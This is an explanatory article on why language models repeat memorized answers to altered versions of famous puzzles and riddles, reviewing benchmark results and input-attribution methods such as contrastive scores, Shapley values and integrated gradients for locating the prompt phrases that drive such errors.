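# Attribution analysis of language-model failures on altered versions of famous puzzles and riddles

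## What goes wrong when a language model meets an altered version of a famous puzzle?

Large language models, the text-continuing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer most famous puzzles and riddles correctly. But when someone changes a detail so that the published answer no longer fits, the models often give that answer anyway. Researchers have found this failure in riddles, logic puzzles, probability paradoxes and school arithmetic. The usual explanation is that familiar wording triggers the familiar answer, and the changed detail has too little influence to prevent it. Attribution analysis can test this explanation by scoring how much each part of the prompt (the text a user gives the model) contributes to the model's answer.

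A model does not work on letters or on whole sentences. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, give the example of "strawberry", which may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". From the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many next-token probabilities, and since such products become tiny, researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

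$$\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t \log P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{prompt, earlier tokens})$$

An answer's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. It is zero for a certain answer and falls further below zero as the answer becomes less likely. If a model gives "switch" a probability of 0.8 and "stay" 0.2, the log-probabilities (with natural logarithms) are about −0.22 and −1.61. A user who sees only "switch" can't tell how likely "stay" was, and an accuracy score doesn't show this either.

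### Three altered puzzles

In the old river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, the first will eat the second. He needs seven crossings: he takes the goat over, returns, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns, and takes the goat over again. Williams and Huckle changed the boat for their question set *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, which *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) reprints. Their boat has "three secure separate compartments", so the farmer can take everything over in one crossing.

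In this example, the *original puzzle* is the wolf, goat and cabbage problem with the small boat, and the *altered puzzle* is Williams and Huckle's version. The *memorized answer* is the seven-crossing plan, which is the published answer to the original and is wrong for the altered version. The *altered detail* is the wording about the compartments. The *trigger phrases* are parts of the wording shared by both versions, such as "a wolf, a goat, and a cabbage", that may call up the memorized answer. Anyone who marks a phrase in a prompt as a trigger is guessing about its effect on the model.

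The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* reports models' replies to an even simpler version. A farmer has two chickens and a boat with room for "one person and two animals", and the model must give the minimum number of crossings. The answer is one, but some models proposed five. When a user added that the farmer did not need to cross the river at all, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced a plan with nine crossings. These are old models, and the replies circulated on social media because they were absurd, so they don't show how often the failure happens. They do complicate the idea that a particular phrase triggers the failure, because the chicken prompt keeps the farmer, the river and the small boat but not the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. Five is also not the published answer to the original puzzle. If the models drew on that puzzle, they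 seem to have copied its ferrying procedure and arrived at the number of crossings by following it.

The second example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. *Modeling the Monty Hall Decision Problem with Reaction Kinetics* (2025) gives the standard argument for switching. The first door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, so the other two together have a 2/3 chance, and once the host opens one of them, the other unopened door has the whole 2/3 chance. Many people find this hard to believe, and the mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly did not accept it until he saw a computer simulation.

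Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, reversed the answer by changing the prize. Their doors hide a car and two sheep. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, and the contestant wants this "golden sheep", not the car. The contestant can tell the two sheep apart, but the host doesn't know that either is special. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door with a sheep behind it, at random if he has a choice, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one. Should the contestant switch or not, or does it make no difference?

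At the start the first door is equally likely to hide any of the three:

- If it hides the golden sheep, the host has only the ordinary sheep to show. The contestant is sure to see what he saw, so this case keeps its full weight of 1/3.
- If it hides the car, the host can show either sheep and shows the ordinary one half the time. The weight is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host has to show the golden one. That did not happen, so the weight is zero.

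The chance that the golden sheep is behind the first door is therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and the contestant should stay. Avena and colleagues tested eight models, each with and without a written chain of reasoning, and found that several answered "switch". They give no count. The case is also less clean than the river crossing, because the right answer takes a calculation that many people would get wrong. A model could arrive at "switch" through a slip in the arithmetic, or by luck, since the prompt offers only three options. The wrong answer fits the idea of a memorized solution without proving it.

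The third example is a riddle about a surgeon. A father and son are in a car crash that kills the father. The son is rushed to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues note that the boy could just as well have two fathers, and that language models reliably give the intended answer. Evidence that Riley Goodside published in 2024 indicates that models still give it when the parent who died is explicitly the mother, or when the surgeon is emphatically described as a man. A more heavily altered version leaves nothing to explain, because the mother dies in the crash and the surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says that he cannot operate on his son. This example is the least well documented of the three, since Grzankowski and colleagues describe the models' answers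 only for the two milder versions and quote none of them.

The table marks up the three altered puzzles.

| Altered puzzle | Likely trigger phrases | Altered detail | Memorized answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing | Farmer, river, "a wolf, a goat, and a cabbage" | "three secure separate compartments" | Seven crossings, goat first | One crossing with everything aboard |
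| Monty Hall | Three doors, a car, a host who opens a door, the offer to switch | The contestant wants the "golden sheep", which the host cannot recognise | Switch | Do not switch |
| Surgeon | Car crash, hospital, "I can't operate", "my son" | The mother died; the surgeon "is the boy's father" | The surgeon is the boy's mother | The surgeon is the boy's father |

The altered details vary considerably in size. The river crossing is changed by four words in one place. The surgeon riddle is changed in two places, and the change to the Monty Hall variant runs through several sentences, none of which reverses the answer alone. Any method that scores one word at a time will be easier to apply to the river crossing than to the Monty Hall variant.

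Grzankowski and colleagues advise against concluding from such examples that the models cannot reason, and they point to a similar error in people. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. People give the learned answer too quickly, but nobody infers that they are incapable of checking it. On this view, the surgeon error shows how a model responded to one prompt and does not settle what the model can do. That seems right for single examples, but whether the error is an occasional lapse or the normal result depends on how often it occurs.

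### How often models fail

Much of the early material came from people who collected prompts that fooled chatbots. The best-known collection may be MisguidedAttention, which the programmer cpldcpu publishes on GitHub. According to SourcePulse's *MisguidedAttention* page, it consists of variations on well-known logic puzzles, riddles and paradoxes that expose, among other things, the *Einstellung* effect, psychology's term for fixation on a familiar pattern. Trick questions help researchers find failures, but to measure them, researchers also need to know how the same model does on the originals.

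Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Riddle Riddle* using 30 riddles from the internet. They changed a few words in each so that the trick disappeared and a literal answer was enough. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, because Monday is the day after Sunday. Another original describes something that speaks "without a mouth" and hears "without ears", which is an echo. The altered version has a mouth, ears and a body, so the answer is a person.

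Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, which makes 5,400 responses. The instruction was always the same and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the responses, and a human coder who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with its grades. After the researchers had removed 87 empty or ambiguous responses, the models stood at 84.9% correct on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered set, by very different margins:

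| Model | Original riddles, % correct | Altered riddles, % correct | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 17.4 |
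| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 10.0 |

General ability does not explain this order. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the originals and the worst on the altered versions, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came second on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both, so a model can know the original riddles and still solve the altered ones. Across the nine models, though, Fascendini and colleagues found that the better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. All these figures describe answers given without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out extended reasoning before it answers.

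People can usually solve the altered riddles. A hundred adults recruited through Princeton University each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper. They got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, whereas the models did better on the originals. The comparison is slightly unfair on the originals, because the researchers discarded the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle and could not do the same for the models. This hardly affects the result for the altered versions, where people saw the same odd questions as the models and had the same reason to suspect a trick, but mostly gave the plain answer.

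Fascendini and colleagues raise the objection that it is reasonable for a model to expect a trick, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. Some of the altered items encourage this expectation, too. "What do you call a fly with wings?" is a strange thing to ask if the answer is "a fly". The researchers reply that it makes no difference whether we call the expectation reasonable, because the model still fails to check whether this question needs a trick. That reply works for accuracy, but the study does not distinguish between a model that expects some trick and one that retrieves a particular answer. Its graders recorded whether a wrong response used "inventive" reasoning, meaning some trick or non-literal reading, and 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles did. They did not record how many of those responses gave the memorized answer and how many made up a new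 trick.

In the main analysis, the researchers accepted any logically valid answer, and for a few altered items the accepted answers include the memorized one. A model that explains the Monday version by a horse named Sunday can therefore score as correct. With a stricter key that allows only one intended answer per item, the gap between originals and altered versions grows somewhat. So the 50.7% figure, if anything, overstates how well the models did, but the remaining 49.3% does not measure how often they recited the memorized answer.

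*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 59.73% of the variants. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also solved more than half, while GPT-4o solved 29.53%. The five open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers write that models are nearly perfect on the original puzzles and that people beat them on the variants, but they give no figures for either claim, so the size of the models' drop from originals to variants is unknown.

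The printed examples are more informative than the totals. In one original puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. The chance that at least two of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they follow one another around and never collide. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One reply quoted the new words and explicitly reinterpreted them as "randomly pick a direction". In that case the model had plainly processed the altered detail, but the detail did not change its answer. One could argue in the model's defense that the phrase is so odd that most readers would suspect a mistake.

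Another puzzle in the set offers a condemned man three rooms. In the traditional version, the safe room holds lions that have not eaten for three years and are therefore dead. The variant shortens the fast to three days, but all three models still chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or too weak to do harm. This looks very much like a memorized answer with a reason invented to fit. The official answer is also debatable. It is the first room, on the grounds that its raging fires are in a fireplace, but the prompt's wording there ("full of fireplace of raging fires") is garbled. Fascendini and colleagues altered the same riddle more carefully. They also cut the fast to three days, but their first room is empty. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues marked replies that differed from their own answer as wrong, even when they were plausible, so part of the reported failure rate is probably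 due to the answer key.

The largest drop reported here comes from RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built from brain-teasers and children's reasoning problems. It pairs 158 text problems with altered versions. One original asks when two cars will meet if they leave cities 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. The average score across more than twenty models was about 52 points lower on the altered problems. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.08 to 29.87 and DeepSeek-R1 from 86.46 to 22.66, although both reason at length before they answer. Part of the gap comes from the design, since the researchers chose originals that leading models already handled well. That can explain the high scores on the originals, but hardly the scores in the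 twenties on the altered versions.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they took the alterations for typing errors. They told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. This helped a little, but the average score on the altered problems was still about 47 points below the score on the originals, and some models began to find fault with originals that were sound. Assuming a typing error may explain individual replies, such as the one about the ants, but on this evidence it explains only a small part of the failures.

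All of these models date from before the summer of 2026, most of those in the last two benchmarks are considerably older, and developers have since released newer ones. Results ranged from 34.6% to 86.0% within one study, so an average is not a reliable guide to how an untested model would perform.

Accuracy figures, for old models or new ones, cannot show which parts of a prompt caused a wrong answer. A model that answers with the horse when the cowboy rides out on Monday may be responding to "cowboy" and "rode into town on Sunday", which belong to this one riddle, or to "How is this possible?", which is common to the whole genre. Nine of the thirty pairs in *The Riddle Riddle* contain a question about how something is possible, and seven more end in "What am I?", so more than half of the items carry a stock question that could by itself trigger a search for a trick. "Monday" may have had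 no effect, or it may have favoured the right answer but been outweighed by other words. The response and the score are the same in each case. Fascendini and colleagues write that they have not pinpointed which features of the riddles are responsible, and the other benchmarks likewise grade outputs without measuring what each phrase contributed.

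## How does input attribution put a number on each part of a prompt?

Input attribution scores how much each part of a prompt contributes to the output. To compute these scores, a researcher first has to choose a target, a single number that describes the output and changes when the prompt changes. For altered puzzles, a badly chosen target leads to high scores for words unrelated to the mistake.

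### Choosing the target

Suppose a model is given the altered surgeon riddle, in which the surgeon "is the boy's father", and its answer so far is "The surgeon is the boy's". The next word will probably be "mother" or "father". The simplest target is the log-probability of the wrong word, log P(mother | prompt). A phrase gets a high score if removing it would make "mother" less likely.

Much of the prompt raises this probability for reasons that also make "father" more likely. The sentence needs a noun, the riddle is about a family, and a person who calls a boy "my son" is one of his parents. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, demonstrate the problem with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues with "barking". When they asked why the model predicted "barking", a standard method gave the highest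 score to "from", the last word of the prompt. "From" does call for a verb ending in "-ing" here, but "crying" and "walking" end that way too. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out. When they compared "barking" with "walking", "stop" stood out.

For the same reason, "why mother and not father?" is a better question about the riddle than "why mother?". The *contrastive score* turns it into a number. For a prompt $x$ it is

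$$C(x) = \log P(\text{memorized answer} \mid x) - \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid x)$$

A positive score means that the memorized answer is more likely than the correct one. At a score of 3 it is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely, and at 0 the two are equally likely. A phrase that raises the log-probabilities of both answers by 5 scores 5 on the simple target and 0 on the contrastive one.

Some researchers define the score with logits, which are the raw numbers a model computes for each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The probability of token $a$ is $e^{z_a}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all tokens $k$, where $z$ stands for the logits. Two candidates for the same position share that sum, so it cancels:

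$$\log P(a) - \log P(b) = z_a - z_b$$

For one-token answers, the difference in logits is therefore the same quantity as the contrastive score.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive scores find the right words, using sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". On GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores were generally better at identifying the deciding word, while the simple scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage usually grew with the distance between the deciding word and the answer. This is encouraging for puzzles, where the altered detail can come several sentences before the answer, although agreement within one sentence is a much easier case than a riddle.

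"Mother" and "father" are convenient because the two answers differ in one word. The seven-crossing and one-crossing plans for the river puzzle differ from the first step, and the longer plan has a lower total log-probability partly because it has more tokens. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deals with length by averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the first token at which a response went wrong and an alternative token that puts the response back on a correct path. It found a clean pair in only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures collected, depending on the benchmark. With puzzles, a researcher can avoid most of this difficulty by asking for a single word or number.

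### Removing one phrase at a time

Occlusion is the most direct method. The researcher removes or replaces a phrase, runs the model again and records how far the target moved. When every phrase takes its turn, the method is also known as leave-one-out. For phrase $i$ the score is

$$\text{LOO}_i = C(x) - C(x \text{ without } i)$$

A positive score means the phrase pushed the model towards the memorized answer, and a negative score means it pushed the model towards the correct one. A prompt with $n$ phrases takes $n + 1$ runs, one with the full prompt and one with each phrase removed. The researcher needs the probabilities of both answers but not access to the model's internals.

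A word's score can change depending on what replaces it, because each replacement tests something different. In the altered cowboy riddle, the man rides out on Monday instead of Sunday. Deleting "Monday" leaves a sentence that ends in "on", so a change in the score could come from the broken grammar. A neutral phrase such as "a later day" keeps the sentence intact but also keeps part of the meaning. Replacing "Monday" with "Sunday" restores the original riddle, so the comparison measures the effect of the alteration.

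Leave-one-out has a second weakness, which is that it only ever compares the full prompt with a prompt that lacks one phrase. Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this restriction. Imagine adding the phrases to an empty prompt one by one and noting how much each addition changes the target. The contribution of a phrase can depend on what is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, gives the formula, which for the contrastive score reads

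$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[C(S \cup \{i\}) - C(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all phrases, and $S$ is any group that leaves out phrase $i$. The term in brackets is the change in score from adding phrase $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the phrases in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to the difference in score between the full prompt and the empty one, whereas leave-one-out scores may not.

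### Two trigger phrases that hide each other

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. The altered surgeon riddle contains two trigger phrases, A ("I can't operate") and B ("my son"), and an altered detail, D ("is the boy's father"). The rest of the prompt stays in place. Either trigger phrase is enough to call up the memorized answer, so the contrastive score rises by 4 whether the prompt contains A, B or both. D always subtracts 1.

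| Phrases present | Contrastive score (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| A and B | 4 |
| D | −1 |
| A and D | 3 |
| B and D | 3 |
| A, B and D | 3 |

The full prompt scores 3, so the model answers "mother", which is wrong. Removing either A or B leaves the score at 3, because the other is still there. Removing D raises the score to 4. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and −1 for D. Read literally, they mean that neither trigger phrase matters and that the only phrase with any influence favours the correct answer, which doesn't explain the model's error.

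The Shapley values are different. Three phrases can be added in six orders. In three of them, A comes before B and adds 4. In the other three, B is already there and A adds nothing, so the average for A is 2. B also averages 2, and D gets −1. The three values sum to 3, as they should.

Removing A and B together lowers the score from 3 to −1, a change of 4, and the model now favours "father" by a factor of about 2.7. Removing one phrase at a time cannot detect redundant trigger phrases, because whichever one remains keeps the answer the same.

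Shapley values alone do not reveal the redundancy either. If A and B each added 2 independently, their Shapley values would still be 2 and 2, but their leave-one-out scores would be 2 and 2 instead of 0 and 0. A researcher who computes both can tell the cases apart. Leave-one-out scores can also overstate an effect. If the memorized answer came up only when A and B were both present, removing either would lower the score by 4, and the two scores would add up to 8 for a joint effect of 4.

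Redundant cues are a realistic concern with famous riddles, because a distinctive story or a stock question such as "What am I?" might be enough on its own to make a model respond as if the riddle had a trick.

### Following the gradient

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a phrase without removing it. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The gradient measures how fast the target would change if these numbers changed slightly. An ordinary run of the model, from input to output, is a *forward pass*. A *backward pass* then works from the output back to the input and computes the gradients for all tokens at once.

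The simplest signed method multiplies the gradient by the embedding. For token $i$ with embedding $x_i$, the contrastive version is

$$S_i = \nabla_{x_i} C(x) \cdot x_i$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Yin and Neubig call this contrastive gradient × input. It takes one forward and one backward pass. Some researchers use only the size of the gradient, but a size has no sign, so it cannot tell a trigger phrase that favours "mother" from an altered detail that favours "father".

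The gradient with respect to an input can be zero even when that input changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable, $x$, that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method assigns $x$ no attribution, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

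The invented riddle has the same shape. Let $a$, $b$ and $d$ run from 0, when a phrase is absent, to 1, when it is fully present, and let the contrastive score be

$$C = 4\min(a+b,\,1) - d$$

This reproduces all eight rows of the table. With the full prompt, $a + b$ is 2, well inside the flat region. Gradient × input gives 0 for A, 0 for B and −1 for D, the same scores as leave-one-out.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input and collects the gradients on the way:

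$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the riddle, A and B grow together from 0 to 1. During the first half of the path, their sum is below 1 and the gradient for each is 4. During the second half, the gradient for each is 0. A and B therefore get 2 each, and D gets −1. These are the same as the Shapley values, which add up to 3.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign different scores to the same inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit for the output of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values give half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the preference for one answer over the other as somewhat subjective. Reasonable rules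 for dividing credit can therefore produce different attribution scores for the same model behavior.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline. For text, they used embeddings of all zeros as the baseline. The method therefore evaluates the model on inputs that no user could type, because neither the zero embedding nor the points between it and a real word's embedding correspond to words. Bau Lab lists alternatives such as padding tokens and average embeddings, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

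One of their experiments resembles the search for trigger phrases in puzzles. They trained a small network to predict what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Integrated gradients gave high scores to sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a number. The scores also showed that the network had wrongly learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A language model trained on thousands of copies of a riddle may have learned similar associations, but the network in this experiment only chose among a few categories and did not write answers.

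Tan and colleagues applied another backward method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, to language models. It divides the difference in logits between the wrong and the right token among the parts of the last layer, then the layer before, and so on back to the prompt, with a separate rule for each type of component. Computing the prompt's scores takes a single backward pass. In one case, the user forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, wrote one anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against this choice, but its score wasn't negative. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the word's score was clearly negative.

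This resembles a case where an altered detail has too little influence. Across four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues found that too little weight on relevant words was the most common type of failure among the failures they could explain. On three benchmarks, the researchers found a plausible cause in the prompt's scores in most cases, but many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. These results come from small models and from the minority of failures with a clean token pair. They also depend on the researchers' opinion of which words deserved more weight. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected more generally that early versions of relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input.

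### Jacobian Scopes

A more recent gradient method dates from January 2026. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the vector $y$ that the model computes at the last position, just before it turns this vector into logits. The Jacobian $J_t$ is a table of gradients that records how each entry of $y$ responds to each entry of the embedding of token $t$. The full table would take thousands of backward passes in a large model. To avoid this, they choose one direction $v$ and compute only the effect along it:

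$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2$$

A token's influence is the largest shift in direction $v$ that a small change of fixed size in the token's embedding could cause. One backward pass gives the influence of every token. In a timed example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

The three variants differ in their choice of $v$. Semantic Scope uses the vector that produces the logit of a chosen word, so it measures influence on that word. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change most affects the next-token probabilities as a whole. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$, because the length of $y$ controls how confident the prediction is. In one Semantic Scope demonstration, a small Llama model described a person as "liberal" mainly because of the word "Columbia" and as "conservative" mainly because of "the South".

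Liu and colleagues point out that any other choice of $v$ defines a new target. For the surgeon riddle, subtracting the vector for "father" from the vector for "mother" would make the target the contrastive score. But the influence is a length and can't be negative, so "I can't operate" and "is the boy's father" might both score high without any sign that one favors "mother" and the other "father". Semantic Scope, the variant closest to this use, also did worse than plain gradient × input on both Qwen models in a test that removed the top-scored tokens. Fisher Scope did better than gradient × input on all six models tested, usually by a small margin.

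### Reading the attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer contains many *attention heads*. At the position the model is processing, a head assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much of that token's information the head passes on. Every run computes these weights anyway, so averaging them over all heads is an easy way to get a rough attribution.

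The average is unreliable. After a few layers, the vector stored at the position of "operate" also carries information about "surgeon" and other earlier words, and a high weight on that position does not reveal which of them mattered. *Attention rollout* tries to correct for this by multiplying the weights through the layers. If $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of weights in layer $\ell$, adjusted for the information that bypasses attention, then the combined table is

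$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\,\tilde A^{(\ell-1)}$$

*Attention flow* treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each token to the output. According to Bau Lab, both methods agree better with the effects of removing tokens than raw attention does.

Some heads are also much more informative than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show one head that concentrates on the numbers a model needs for its answer while two others concentrate on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. It removes random groups of text from a set of training examples, records how the probability of the response changes and fits a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The score for a phrase $s$ is then a weighted sum:

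$$w_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from that head to the phrase, averaged over the response. After this training, a new prompt needs no removals at all.

An average of attention weights can't explain why a model answering an altered puzzle wrote "mother" rather than "father", because the weights at that position are the same whichever word comes next. AT2 with its ordinary coefficients would give each phrase the same score for both words, so the difference would be zero. To answer the contrastive question, a researcher would have to refit the coefficients to predict the contrastive score.

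### What the methods cost

The table compares the methods for a prompt with $n$ phrases. Methods that use gradients or attention weights require access to the model's internals.

| Method | Access required | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Model internals | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Model internals | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
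| Jacobian Scopes | Model internals | One forward and one backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities of both answers | $n + 1$ |
| Shapley values, exact | Probabilities of both answers | $2^n$ |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | Probabilities of both answers | About $n$ for each order |
| Attention average or rollout | Attention weights | One forward pass |
| AT2 | Attention weights | One forward pass, after training with removals |

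With ten phrases, leave-one-out takes 11 runs and exact Shapley values take 1,024. With twenty phrases, the exact values take more than a million. How a researcher divides the prompt therefore affects both the number of runs and how easy the results are to interpret. Single tokens are often too small to interpret, and "three secure separate compartments" makes more sense as one unit than as four or more separate tokens.

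MExGen, a system from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, uses a grammar parser to split a text automatically into sentences, phrases and words. It first scores large units, then splits only the highest-scoring ones and scores their parts. The user can exclude material such as punctuation or standard instructions. MExGen can score units with leave-one-out, with a variant of Shapley values that needs fewer runs because it covers only nearby units, or with C-LIME, which removes a few units at a time and fits a linear formula to the results. The number of runs for each method grows only in proportion to the number of units.

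*Hierarchical perturbation* divides the input into large overlapping chunks, alters each in turn, and splits further only those whose effect on the output exceeds a threshold. If most of a long prompt is irrelevant, the method discards those parts early and saves a lot of computation. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduced the method for images, and the LessWrong post *Why did ChatGPT say that?* describes PIZZA, a tool that applies it to language models.

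*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways of speeding up leave-one-out. When the researcher removes the eighth sentence of a text, the model's calculations for the first seven stay the same, so the software stores and reuses them, which avoids about half the computation. It can also score whole paragraphs first, then score single sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. A smaller model of the same family can compute the scores in place of the large one, or select the passages that the large model then scores. These methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster on models with about 70 billion parameters.

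These savings matter for long documents and for experiments with thousands of prompts. A single riddle is short enough for the full calculation, and the shortcuts could produce errors because they discard text based on partial removals. In the invented example, if A and B are in different chunks, removing either chunk leaves the other trigger phrase in place, so a hierarchical method drops both. If they are in the same chunk, the chunk scores 4, but each phrase scores 0 after the split. *Believe The HiPe* acknowledges that the method misses features whose joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. AttriBoT assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on a set of questions about several documents, but the assumption could fail for a riddle with several redundant clues.

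Closed models are harder to study. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes the output of a closed model as fixed and computes the token scores with a smaller open model. When a service returns only text, MExGen can measure how similar the response to a shortened prompt is to the original response. The resulting rankings only roughly match those from log-probabilities. With one popular similarity measure, the rank correlation was 0.58 in one test and 0.47 in another, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Similarity is also a poor guide when the right and wrong answers differ by one word, as in the surgeon riddle. Running the prompt many times and counting the answers would be safer. If 95 of 100 responses give "mother" and 5 give "father", the estimated contrastive score is log(95/5), or about 2.9, but each removal then takes a hundred runs.

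A substitute model may also make the mistake for a different reason, or not make it at all. In *The Riddle Riddle*, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved far more of the altered items than the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Scores from Haiku could therefore describe how it processes a riddle that it would have answered correctly.

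## How far can attribution scores be trusted?

Even scores computed on the right model can be wrong, and the error is hard to notice. Suppose an attribution for the altered surgeon riddle gives its highest scores to "I can't operate" and "my son". A reader who already suspects these phrases will find the result convincing even if the model actually responded to "car crash". Researchers therefore distinguish *plausibility*, whether an explanation makes sense to people, from *faithfulness*, whether it matches what caused the model's output.

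Faithfulness is difficult to check because there is usually no independent record of which words affected the model's answer. People can mark the words that ought to matter in a riddle, but those may not be the ones that did. Researchers commonly change the input instead and see whether the output changes as the scores predict. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, reports that its method beat simpler ones in all 40 comparisons of this kind on two sets of questions. Other researchers insert the decisive part of a prompt themselves, so they know which part it is.

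### A password hidden in irrelevant text

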